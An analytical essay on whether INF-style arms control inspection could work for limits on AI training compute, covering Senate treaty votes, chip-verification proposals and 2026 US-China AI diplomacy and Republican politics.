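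| Chemical Weapons Convention | Republican | Democrat | Many | Yes | International agency | 53% |
| Test ban, 1999 | Democrat | Democrat | Many | Possible | International agency | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | Republican | Republican | 2 | No | Nobody | 100% |
| New START | Democrat | Democrat | 2 | Mostly military sites | The other party | 33% |

Every treaty signed by a Republican president won a majority of Republican votes, but neither of the two signed by a Democrat did. The president at the time of the vote seems to have mattered less, since Republicans supported START II under Clinton as strongly as they had supported the INF Treaty under Reagan.

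Republicans sometimes supported earlier treaties signed by Democrats. John F. Kennedy's 1963 test ban won 76 percent of their votes, and Lyndon Johnson's Non-Proliferation Treaty won 80 percent, though Nixon was president by the time of the vote. The difference between those votes and later ones fits the argument that polarization has made it harder for Democratic presidents to win Republican support.

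The case for treaty design rests mainly on a comparison between START II and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bush's administration signed them ten days apart in January 1993, and the Senate approved both under Clinton, in January 1996 and April 1997. Republican support fell from 91 percent for START II to 53 percent for the chemical treaty, even though the presidents were the same. The chemical treaty sent an international agency's inspectors into private companies, while START II relied on the two governments' own inspectors. But the chemical treaty's security benefits were also less certain, and some Republicans may have voted against it for that reason alone, so design cannot explain the whole difference.

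Treaty design explains little of the Republican opposition to New START. Much like START I, it was a bilateral treaty with national inspectors, and critics hardly mentioned those inspectors. Yet Republican support was 55 percentage points lower than for START I. The president's party, or at least his reputation, better explains the drop, though worries about Russia and missile defense also contributed.

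The security explanation fits the INF Treaty well, since Moscow had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Washington. Orrin Hatch and Pete Wilson, the conservatives who supported it early, praised the treaty itself, though they might not have mentioned trust in Reagan even if it had influenced them. But senators approved Open Skies without opposition even though they expected little direct benefit, and every Republican who voted supported the Moscow Treaty, which had no inspections. If verified security gains had been their main test, those votes should have been closer.

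Treaty design explains what opponents complained about better than it explains how many opponents there were. Jesse Helms voted against both the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, though he made different arguments against each.

### Why no firm verdict is possible

Eight votes are too few to tell apart explanations that overlap so much. The two treaties a Democrat signed differed from the others in subject, period and design, and reclassifying a single case can change the pattern.

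The treaties that reached a vote were also not a random sample. Senators never voted on the biological weapons protocol, and in 1987 Reagan's officials narrowed the INF inspections before he signed the treaty. If the treaty had kept their original proposal for visits to suspect sites, senators might have raised more objections about private property and foreign access. The votes therefore probably understate the resistance a more intrusive design would meet.

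Presidents also choose which treaties to sign. A hawk who signs only treaties that clearly favor the United States will have a better record in the Senate than a dove who signs weaker ones, even if senators ignore both men's reputations. In the Nixon-to-China theory, people trust the hawk because he is selective. The effects of the president and the security argument are therefore hard to separate even in principle, except in an experiment that keeps the treaty the same.

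Soviet decline further complicates the question. It made Moscow more willing to accept unequal cuts and foreign inspectors, and Americans less afraid of what Moscow might do. In the worked example, lower fear would raise voters' initial belief that a treaty was good, and so reduce the value of a hawk's endorsement. A Democratic president might have won approval for a similar treaty in those years.

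By a rough estimate, the INF Treaty could have passed in 1988 even if a Democratic president had signed it. It needed 15 Republican votes if all 51 Democrats who supported it still did so. With the same share of Republicans that New START won in 2010, it would have had 15 of the 46, exactly enough. The parties were less polarized in 1988, so it might well have won a few more. Reagan's reputation may have added more than 20 votes without changing the outcome.

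## Can AI development be inspected as missiles were?

Inspectors could count the chips in a declared AI data center much as they counted missiles in 1988. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, because the records that would show it may also contain military and commercial secrets. Engineers have proposed devices that would reveal only the information needed to check compliance with a treaty, but by 2025 most had not been proved to work against a determined government. Most proposals aim to limit training runs, which are the computations that produce AI models and often use many thousands of chips for weeks.

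### How much access is too much?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the underlying problem a trade-off between transparency and security. Access must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage and decides to use it. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two governments cannot reach an agreement, even when both would gain from one.

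Their model states the first requirement precisely. Leaving out a discount for future gains, a government will keep an agreement that has no inspectors if:

[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that foreign intelligence detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that the other side can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the effort.

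Suppose p is 10 percent, S is 20 and k is 1. If G is 50, the agreement holds as long as intelligence would catch at least 11 percent of unfinished efforts. If G is 150, it would have to catch 67 percent, which might require inspectors. If G is above 210, the agreement fails even if detection is certain, because the effort might succeed before anyone could respond. Some people expect the first country to build a very advanced AI system to gain a lasting advantage over all others, and a government that believed this would put G very high.

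The second requirement can lead even a government with nothing to hide to refuse inspectors. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office, because it had also hidden the weapons programs, but what they learned there could have helped the United States overthrow Saddam. Washington took his resistance as a sign of guilt.

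According to Coe and Vaynman, the INF Treaty became possible when both governments decided that narrower inspections were safe enough. The Americans found a way to check missiles leaving a Soviet plant without learning the details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly protecting bureaucratic incompetence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another such method, a detector that used neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25.

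### Two tests for a technology

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily an observer can tell the military use of 24 technologies from their civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. An agreement needs more monitoring when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and the monitors will learn more beyond what they need to check when the technology is widely used.

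| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited access |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since about 1970: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

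A technology can move from one group to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos and building distinct rockets for space, and the United States stopped asking for inspectors.

A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. The Reagan administration, which later admitted Soviet inspectors to missile bases, would not let them examine its satellites. In 1984 it told Congress that such inspections could reveal too much about American forces and industry.

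A missile plant does well on both tests. The inspectors at Votkinsk had to tell one kind of missile from another, but not missiles from consumer goods. They learned little about the rest of the Soviet economy from what they saw at the gate.

An AI data center does badly on both tests. The same chips can train a model for a bank or an army, and Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Vaynman and Volpe did not rate data centers. They also left out components such as microprocessors, but expected most of what they left out to fail both tests.

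A treaty could avoid the first test by limiting every very large training run, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars, when governments could not tell factories for civilian vehicles from potential arms factories. They could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but very costly. A limit on training would likewise stop useful models along with dangerous ones. It also would not help with the second test, because inspectors would still be entering a building that holds other people's secrets.

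### What would replace the INF tools

Three proposals describe how such a limit might work. Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of them at the RAND research organization, combine methods into six layers that could back each other up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draft a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at everything. The table matches the three papers' ideas to the INF tools. The last column reflects estimates from 2024 and 2025, so some methods may have advanced since.

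| INF tool | Proposed AI counterpart | How ready |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Owners report their chips and keep records of what the chips compute | Reporting is possible now, but checking the records needs more research |
| Baseline counts | Inspectors count the chips and install cameras | Possible now |
| Portal monitoring | Governments track new chips from the factory, and devices limit or read the data leaving a group of chips | Limits need minor changes to equipment; devices that read data are unproven |
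| Quota visits | Inspectors visit declared and suspected sites | Possible now if the host agrees |
| Satellites | Satellite images and other intelligence | Available, but images are only a supplement |

Counting chips is the easy part of inspecting AI development. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections immediately, with cameras to check that declared chips stay in place. Governments could also locate chips by timing their replies to signals from servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far away they are. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies.

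Checking the record of what chips compute is harder. An inspector could rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match, then add up the chips' working hours to check that too few were left over for a secret training run. But to rerun the work without exposing the code, the two governments would need a data center that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

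The closest equivalent to the gate at Votkinsk is a limit on the data that can leave a group of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out only a little text. Without reading any code, inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with one another but let very little data out, which would make the group nearly useless for a larger training run.

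Other devices would reveal more. A network tap could copy the data passing between chips, and a secure processor beside each chip could compare that chip's memory with the declared work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that a government could probably evade this kind of monitoring until the technology improved substantially.

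Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes challenge inspections to help find undeclared chips. The INF Treaty had no such inspections, and its inspectors could enter only listed sites. Satellites would help less than they did with missile silos, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many small data centers. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden buildings.

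Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, and a large AI project employs many people who might talk. But interviews and whistleblower programs work only if some of those involved are disloyal or lie badly. The other three layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure signals such as electricity use. They would give stronger evidence but are less ready.

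### How long would a hidden training run take?

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Assume that an advanced chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and that a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a second and reach the limit in about 29 days. A government using 10,000 hidden chips would need about 290 days. Intelligence agencies would have ten times as long to look for the smaller site, though it would be harder to find.

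By the same figures, the banned run would take only about 8 percent of the hours that 100,000 chips can work in a year, so inspectors would need records accounting for roughly 92 percent of a declared site's capacity to rule it out. They would also have to check often, because an inspector who came every two months could arrive after the developers had finished the model and copied it elsewhere. Daley notes that detecting a run this late provides information but no warning.

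Scher and colleagues propose much lower limits. They would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Outside monitored sites, no cluster could have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the assumptions above, one such cluster would need nearly five years to reach the upper limit. But 100 of them working together, with chips costing about $50 million, would need only 18 days if communication didn't slow them down. A small limit on each site therefore works only if inspectors can also prevent sites from combining their computing power.

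Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computation, because developers learn to get the same abilities from less of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed halves every year.

| Years after the treaty | Operations needed for the same ability | 100,000 chips | 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 14 days | 145 days |
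| 2 | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7 days | 72 days |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4 days | 36 days |

After the first year, none of these runs would break the treaty. By the third year, a company could obey the limit and still build a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computation. Missile limits were more stable, because a ground-launched missile that could fly 500 kilometers broke the INF Treaty however its engineers had built it.

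The parties could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor more and smaller sites. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, so the treaty would cover what scientists may study as well as machines. Even that might not be enough because, as Daley points out, some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when someone uses them, with no new training run to detect.

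### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that improvements in monitoring can work against an agreement. He considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. If Washington developed software that could spot an undeclared run in records of chip use, the software might also reveal how often a Chinese laboratory runs experiments or how reliable China's computers are. Beijing would then want to hand over fewer records, which would leave Washington less certain that China was complying. American opponents of the treaty could cite that uncertainty and demand more access, making Beijing still more afraid of spying.

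Daley combines Coe and Vaynman's trade-off with Gallagher's point that politicians decide how much doubt to accept. He adds that governments can store data. Better software might later find new secrets in old computing records, whereas an inspector would learn nothing more from a missile's length ten years after measuring it.

The INF Treaty shows that better instruments can also make agreement easier. The neutron detector helped because inspectors could use it to answer a narrow question while learning little else. Daley's conclusion therefore depends on whether new tools help inspectors detect cheating more than they help them spy, which nobody has measured for AI. His remedy is "filterability", which means that monitors should be able to separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected government should be able to check what they collected and kept. Researchers have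 reduced leaks in six small test cases, but they have not shown that their method would withstand a hostile state.

Daley also assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress. A country that expects a short lead to give it permanent dominance has little reason to reveal its training runs, however well the monitors protect its secrets.

### Is AI impossible to inspect?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject the idea that AI development can be inspected as missiles were. Dodge is also skeptical of nuclear arms control treaties, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that countries compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and that "None of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." One model can draft a legal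 brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. According to a note at the end of the paper, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

The claim is too broad, because some of the four items are easier to measure or limit than others. Inspectors can meter electricity and count chips, and computing time is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. Trained models are much harder to control because they are files that people can copy, and no treaty could sensibly cap engineering talent. The verification proposals therefore mostly focus on chips, because they are expensive and specialized and a large training run needs thousands of them.

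Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on controlling chips. They want Washington to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, and they consider this feasible because the United States and its allies control much of the supply. This concentration of supply would also help inspectors track new chips. But Dodge and Hochberg also describe an alleged scheme to disguise where servers containing restricted chips were going, and report that Chinese organizations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. If chips have already gone missing, the first declarations under a treaty could be wrong. Jesse Helms raised the same doubt about the number of SS-20s.

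Their argument is stronger against a treaty to control what models do. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, write that missile inspectors could rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted. AI researchers have no comparable way to prove that a model is dangerous before it causes harm. Scher and Thiergart also consider model testing an immature science. Even a perfectly verified limit on computation would not show that the permitted models were safe.

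Many writers object that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to help, because AI has many uses, is hard to detect and comes largely from private developers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts that the differences are significant but thinks the critics overlook much of what the comparison is good for, including showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The INF inspections illustrate this. Counting would work well for chips, as it did for missiles, but inspecting from the outside would not, because two identical data centers may be doing entirely different work.

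### Inspecting private companies

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran nuclear weapons programs. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments could verify limits on AI through intrusive inspections or by restricting hardware. Either method would depend on companies that would not be parties to the treaty.

A president can order a military base to admit inspectors, but the owner of a private data center might insist on a warrant, as chemical companies can under the Senate's 1997 conditions. Daley expects national laws to require laboratories and cloud providers to keep records that are hard to falsify. This could reduce the number of visits, but foreign monitors would still need some way to check the records.

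Inspection would also put different secrets at risk. A country that lets a rival measure its missiles reveals something about its forces, while an AI company could lose the model or training methods its business depends on. The nuclear industry had a milder form of this problem. In 1967 West German officials feared that Moscow would use international inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but Vaynman and Volpe report that the officials did not mention wider security risks. Nuclear plants had little connection with the rest of the economy, whereas an AI data center might hold the work of hundreds of customers who have nothing to do with the treaty.

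Several firms would often have to cooperate to account for one training run. One firm may make the chips, another may own the building, and a third may train the model. Each has different secrets to protect, and the firm that owns the building may not know what its customer is computing.

Companies could also gain from verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how foreign buyers use its chips, it might replace some export bans with narrower rules and let American firms sell more. American chemical companies supported foreign inspectors in 1997 partly to protect their exports. Chip makers might see a similar advantage, but a laboratory that sells access to its own models would gain less and risk more.

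Daley warns that a real agreement would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services. Washington faced a smaller version of this problem under the INF Treaty, when it needed five allied countries to consent to Soviet inspections on their territory. A company can rent computing power in a country that hasn't signed the agreement, so an agreement limited to American and Chinese territory would be easy to evade.

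## Would Republicans back an AI agreement with China?

Donald Trump's talks with China about AI involve no limits or inspectors, so they have not yet shown whether Republicans would accept either. The Republicans most active on the subject want to keep American chips out of China, and conservative think tanks warn against signing anything that would restrain American companies. A treaty might still pass, because after the 2026 elections it would need the votes of only 11 of the 44 Republican senators if every Democrat voted yes.

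### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026. Afterwards the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (the administration's new name for AI is "super intelligence") and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

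Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described his plans for the dialogue on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command. That would be useful but limited, because American officials who learn how Chinese laboratories test models still would not know whether those laboratories had tested a particular one.

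The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China's official account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human control of military AI.

He described the understanding in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second promise is much weaker, since under it a commander could order an attack and then let software choose every target.

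VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", which need not refer to weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

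In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower point, that a human would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia in Trump's first administration and led AI policy toward China under Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he called that step sensible but doubted that the two countries would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. The Shenzhen understanding seems to go further than he expected, but it is an unwritten promise, which is easy to make.

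Trump and Xi were likely to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit near Miami, scheduled for December 14 and 15 according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). By early December, they had agreed to nothing that would send inspectors from either country to the other.

### Trump and the China hawks

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he sounded more cautious and said, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful."

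The word "globalist" fits the sovereigntist habit of attacking international bodies, but the rest of his sentence covers any limit, including one that Congress might pass. In September he had given another reason for his reluctance to add guardrails, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. A treaty that kept the United States ahead might satisfy that concern, but it would not reassure someone who objected to foreign authority.

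Trump himself has also proposed international verification. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on September 23, 2025, he promised to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. George W. Bush's administration had rejected an inspection protocol for the same convention in 2001. Using AI to enforce a weapons treaty is a different task from checking AI itself, and Trump did not explain how the system would work. Software might find suspicious patterns in trade records or scientific papers, but someone might still have to enter a laboratory to learn what it was growing. Even so, the pledge is hard to reconcile with a blanket objection to international verification.

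Republicans in Congress have concentrated on chips. *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes a June 2026 event where Banks, of Indiana, said he hoped the United States would "never send" its AI chips to China. Brian Mast of Florida, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that any computing power sold for civilian use in China would also serve its military. He called America the superhero in the contest and China the "supervillain".

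These were arguments about exports, and a politician could consistently deny China chips while supporting a verified limit on AI. David Feith, who handled technology policy on Trump's National Security Council, defended export controls in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) by reminding a Senate committee that Americans would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. But Washington also signed missile treaties with Moscow without ever helping it build missiles, which shows that export controls can coexist with arms control. The harder obstacle is the belief that the AI race has no end, because any pause then seems to help the other side.

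Trump has been more willing than the hawks to sell chips to China. His administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025 and the more powerful H200 that December, but not the company's best chips. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* reported in January 2026 that most Republicans avoided criticizing the decision in public, but two people familiar with the matter described growing unease in private. One of them had heard no support for the policy among House Republicans.

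This complicates any comparison with Reagan, whose reputation as a hawk may have reassured doubters. Trump has seemed less suspicious of China on chips than Banks and Mast are, and in Shenzhen he called Xi a friend. Republicans may still vote for a treaty out of loyalty to him or fear of primary challengers, but a worried hawk could infer little from his signature about whether the treaty was safe.

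### The case against signing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed talks but opposed a formal agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* recommended identifying shared concerns, setting up crisis channels and working toward a common view of military AI, while avoiding enforceable limits. The September and November agreements fit that advice well. A Republican could therefore welcome everything Trump has agreed with Xi and still vote against a treaty.

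R Street based its warning on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, but Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built without restriction, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street argues that in both cases easy defection and weak verification favored the dishonest party.

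The biological example is strong evidence against an unverified treaty, since the convention provided for no inspections, but it does not show what happens when inspectors can enter. R Street argues that even inspectors could not tell a compliant AI program from a cheating one, and that no way of counting a model's parameters, its adjustable internal numbers, tracks what it can do. That is a good objection to limits on models, but most verification proposals would count chips and computing time instead. Better inspection would not have helped in the naval example, because Japan left openly. In 1987 Robin Ranger proposed funding weapons in advance in case the other side broke out of a treaty, and an AI treaty could include something similar, such as chips held in reserve.

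Dodge and Hochberg go further. They think China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey while the Communist Party protected Chinese ones. They also think China is behind and wants to slow everyone down so it can catch up. They compare the danger to German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations.

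Effective inspections could resolve the first complaint but not the second, because a country in the lead loses something from equal limits even if both sides comply. Paul Nitze objected to SALT II on similar grounds in 1979, arguing that the treaty favored Moscow even if Moscow obeyed it.

McGuire distrusts Beijing as much as Dodge and Hochberg do but disagrees with them about what it wants. He thinks China seeks dialogue mainly to gain access to American technology and would refuse any limit that stopped it from catching up. When the Biden administration held talks on AI in 2024, he writes, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. The two accounts can both be right if China wants rules that restrict the leading country more than the one behind. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China technology and go as fast as possible,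 whereas McGuire hopes to create the conditions for an agreement later.

His plan is to tighten export controls until the American lead, which he puts at eight months, grows to 18 or 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to negotiate seriously and to worry about getting caught cheating. This is a coherent way to win concessions, and it resembles the Republican belief that Reagan's military spending made Moscow negotiate. But a larger lead would also give Washington less reason to accept limits on itself, and hawks who oppose a treaty in order to protect an eight-month lead are unlikely to support one when the lead is two years.

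Little of this opposition concerns American sovereignty. Dodge and Hochberg come closest to a sovereignty argument when they attack China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they think would let Beijing set the rules. They recommend "U.S. sovereign action" instead. Neither they nor R Street discusses Chinese inspectors in American data centers, probably because no one has proposed a deal that would admit them.

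There is also a conservative argument for a treaty. Before Xi's September visit, the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to secure "a strong international agreement" to end a reckless competition that raised the risk of people losing control of AI. The article appealed to Trump's pride as a dealmaker and cited Xi's interest in joint AI governance. Its publication in a conservative outlet shows that part of the right considers the idea respectable, but not how many Republican officials agree with it.

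### Could a treaty use the hawks' chip trackers?

Some of the tools an AI treaty would need may come from people who have no interest in one. In early December 2026, three bills aimed at China were close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The bills' sponsors include the Republicans in the table, and each bill also has Democratic support.

| Bill | What it would do | Republican sponsors | Possible use in a treaty |
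|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track advanced chips and report suspected diversion | Bill Huizenga | Locating American-designed chips abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more control over chip exports | Jim Banks, Brian Mast | Little |
| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | Pete Ricketts | Indirect, by keeping chip production in fewer countries |

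The Chip Security Act is the most relevant bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to satisfy it: inspections of the buildings that hold the chips, statements by the companies, and signals from the chips themselves, which are the strictest option. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that tracking was feasible.

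Nvidia has since moved closer to the position of the bill's supporters. Shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in Congress in December, the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If the technology works on a large scale, negotiators will have better evidence of what is practical than they had in 2024 or 2025.

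A treaty would need much more than the act provides. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs all three bills, summed up the idea as tagging "any chip that leaves the United States". The tracking would not cover chips that stay in the country, which China would surely want to know about, or chips that China makes for itself. A chip's location also does not reveal what it is computing, and Beijing would have to trust signals from hardware designed by an American company.

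Access would be balanced very differently than under the INF Treaty, which opened far more Soviet sites than American ones. Feith cites an estimate that American companies would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while the Chinese company Huawei would produce between 62,000 and 160,000. That is between 43 and 111 American chips for every Chinese one. Some of the American chips go abroad, and the number of sites matters too. But if inspectors counted every advanced chip, the Chinese would probably have far more to count in the United States than Americans would have in China.

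China's first declaration would be awkward because an honest one would reveal how many chips the country had obtained in breach of American export rules. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle figure, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's computing power. An amnesty might persuade Beijing to declare these chips, but Banks and Mast would have trouble voting for one.

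The hawks' other measures might make trackers less useful in the long run. In November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips that Chinese companies use through overseas data centers. Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply. The more China relies on its own chips, the fewer chips American trackers could follow. The Match Act would have the opposite effect, because China would find it harder to make its own chips without foreign equipment.

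The bills also show how far Republicans will depart from Trump on China. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got an earlier Banks proposal removed from the defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that this time House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three measures, and that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval on December 3. The defense bill still had to pass. Support had grown after news reports linked Huang to a woman whom American security services suspected of spying for China, an allegation Beijing called groundless.

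The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the administration had not endorsed the bills but had suggested changes to one and added provisions to another. The lawmakers were therefore not quite rebelling. Republicans have shown that they will press Trump to be tougher on China, but whether they would stop him from being softer is untested.

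### How the bargain differs from 1987

Reagan offered senators a treaty that eliminated more Soviet missiles than American ones. The United States is ahead in AI, so the same ceiling for both countries would restrain it first. If a treaty froze the best American models at their present level and let China develop models up to that level, the American lead would disappear in about eight months, by McGuire's estimate. Negotiators could set a lower ceiling for China, but Xi would have little reason to accept it.

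Republicans might still see a benefit in an agreement if they believed that more capable AI threatened Americans no matter who built it. McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used a model to develop a biological weapon. The country leading in AI might give up little by agreeing to withhold models with that ability. But such an agreement would be more like a safety standard than a limit on missiles, and researchers do not yet have the reliable ways to test models that inspectors would need.

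By the end of 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted inspectors at Soviet bases and given up missiles that his predecessors refused to discuss. Xi has agreed to talks, an incident channel and a general principle. He may also see Gorbachev's career as a warning against such concessions. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists believe Soviet arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. Americans who cite the INF Treaty as a success may be reminding Beijing of a Soviet example it wants to avoid.

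The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow may be a better comparison for the new channel. The two governments agreed to it nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. McGuire thinks the crisis gave both a sense of responsibility that China's leaders never acquired. The INF Treaty, with its inspectors, came 24 years after the hotline. The new channel could help in an emergency without making inspections any more likely.

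Private companies also have more at stake now than in 1987, and their interests are less clear than those of the chemical exporters in 1997. Nvidia might welcome a deal that reopened the Chinese market, since by Eastland's account it earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026. But a ceiling on training would reduce demand for its best chips everywhere. The hawks most fear a deal that relaxes export controls, because McGuire and Feith both regard chips as the main American advantage.

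The record of cheating is the closest parallel. Republican critics of the INF Treaty could cite the Krasnoyarsk radar and five official reports of Soviet violations. Critics of China cite smuggled chips and "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on a rival model's answers without permission. Dodge and Hochberg add a spying campaign that Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. A group backed by the Chinese state had used one of Anthropic's tools against about 30 targets and broken into roughly four.

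None of these acts broke an agreement to limit AI, because no such agreement existed. Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers evade American law, which is some evidence of how Beijing would treat an inconvenient treaty, but weaker evidence than a broken agreement would be. In any case, most Republican senators voted for the INF Treaty despite doubts about Moscow. They had a president they trusted, larger cuts from the Soviets than from the United States, and inspectors to verify those cuts. So far, an AI agreement can't be counted on to offer any of these.

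### Eleven Republican votes

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44 when the new Congress begins in January 2027, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes. The number of Republicans it needs depends on how many Democrats oppose it.

| Democrats voting no | Republican votes needed | Share of Republicans |
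|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 25% |
| 5 | 16 | 36% |
| 10 | 21 | 48% |
| 15 | 26 | 59% |
| 20 | 31 | 70% |

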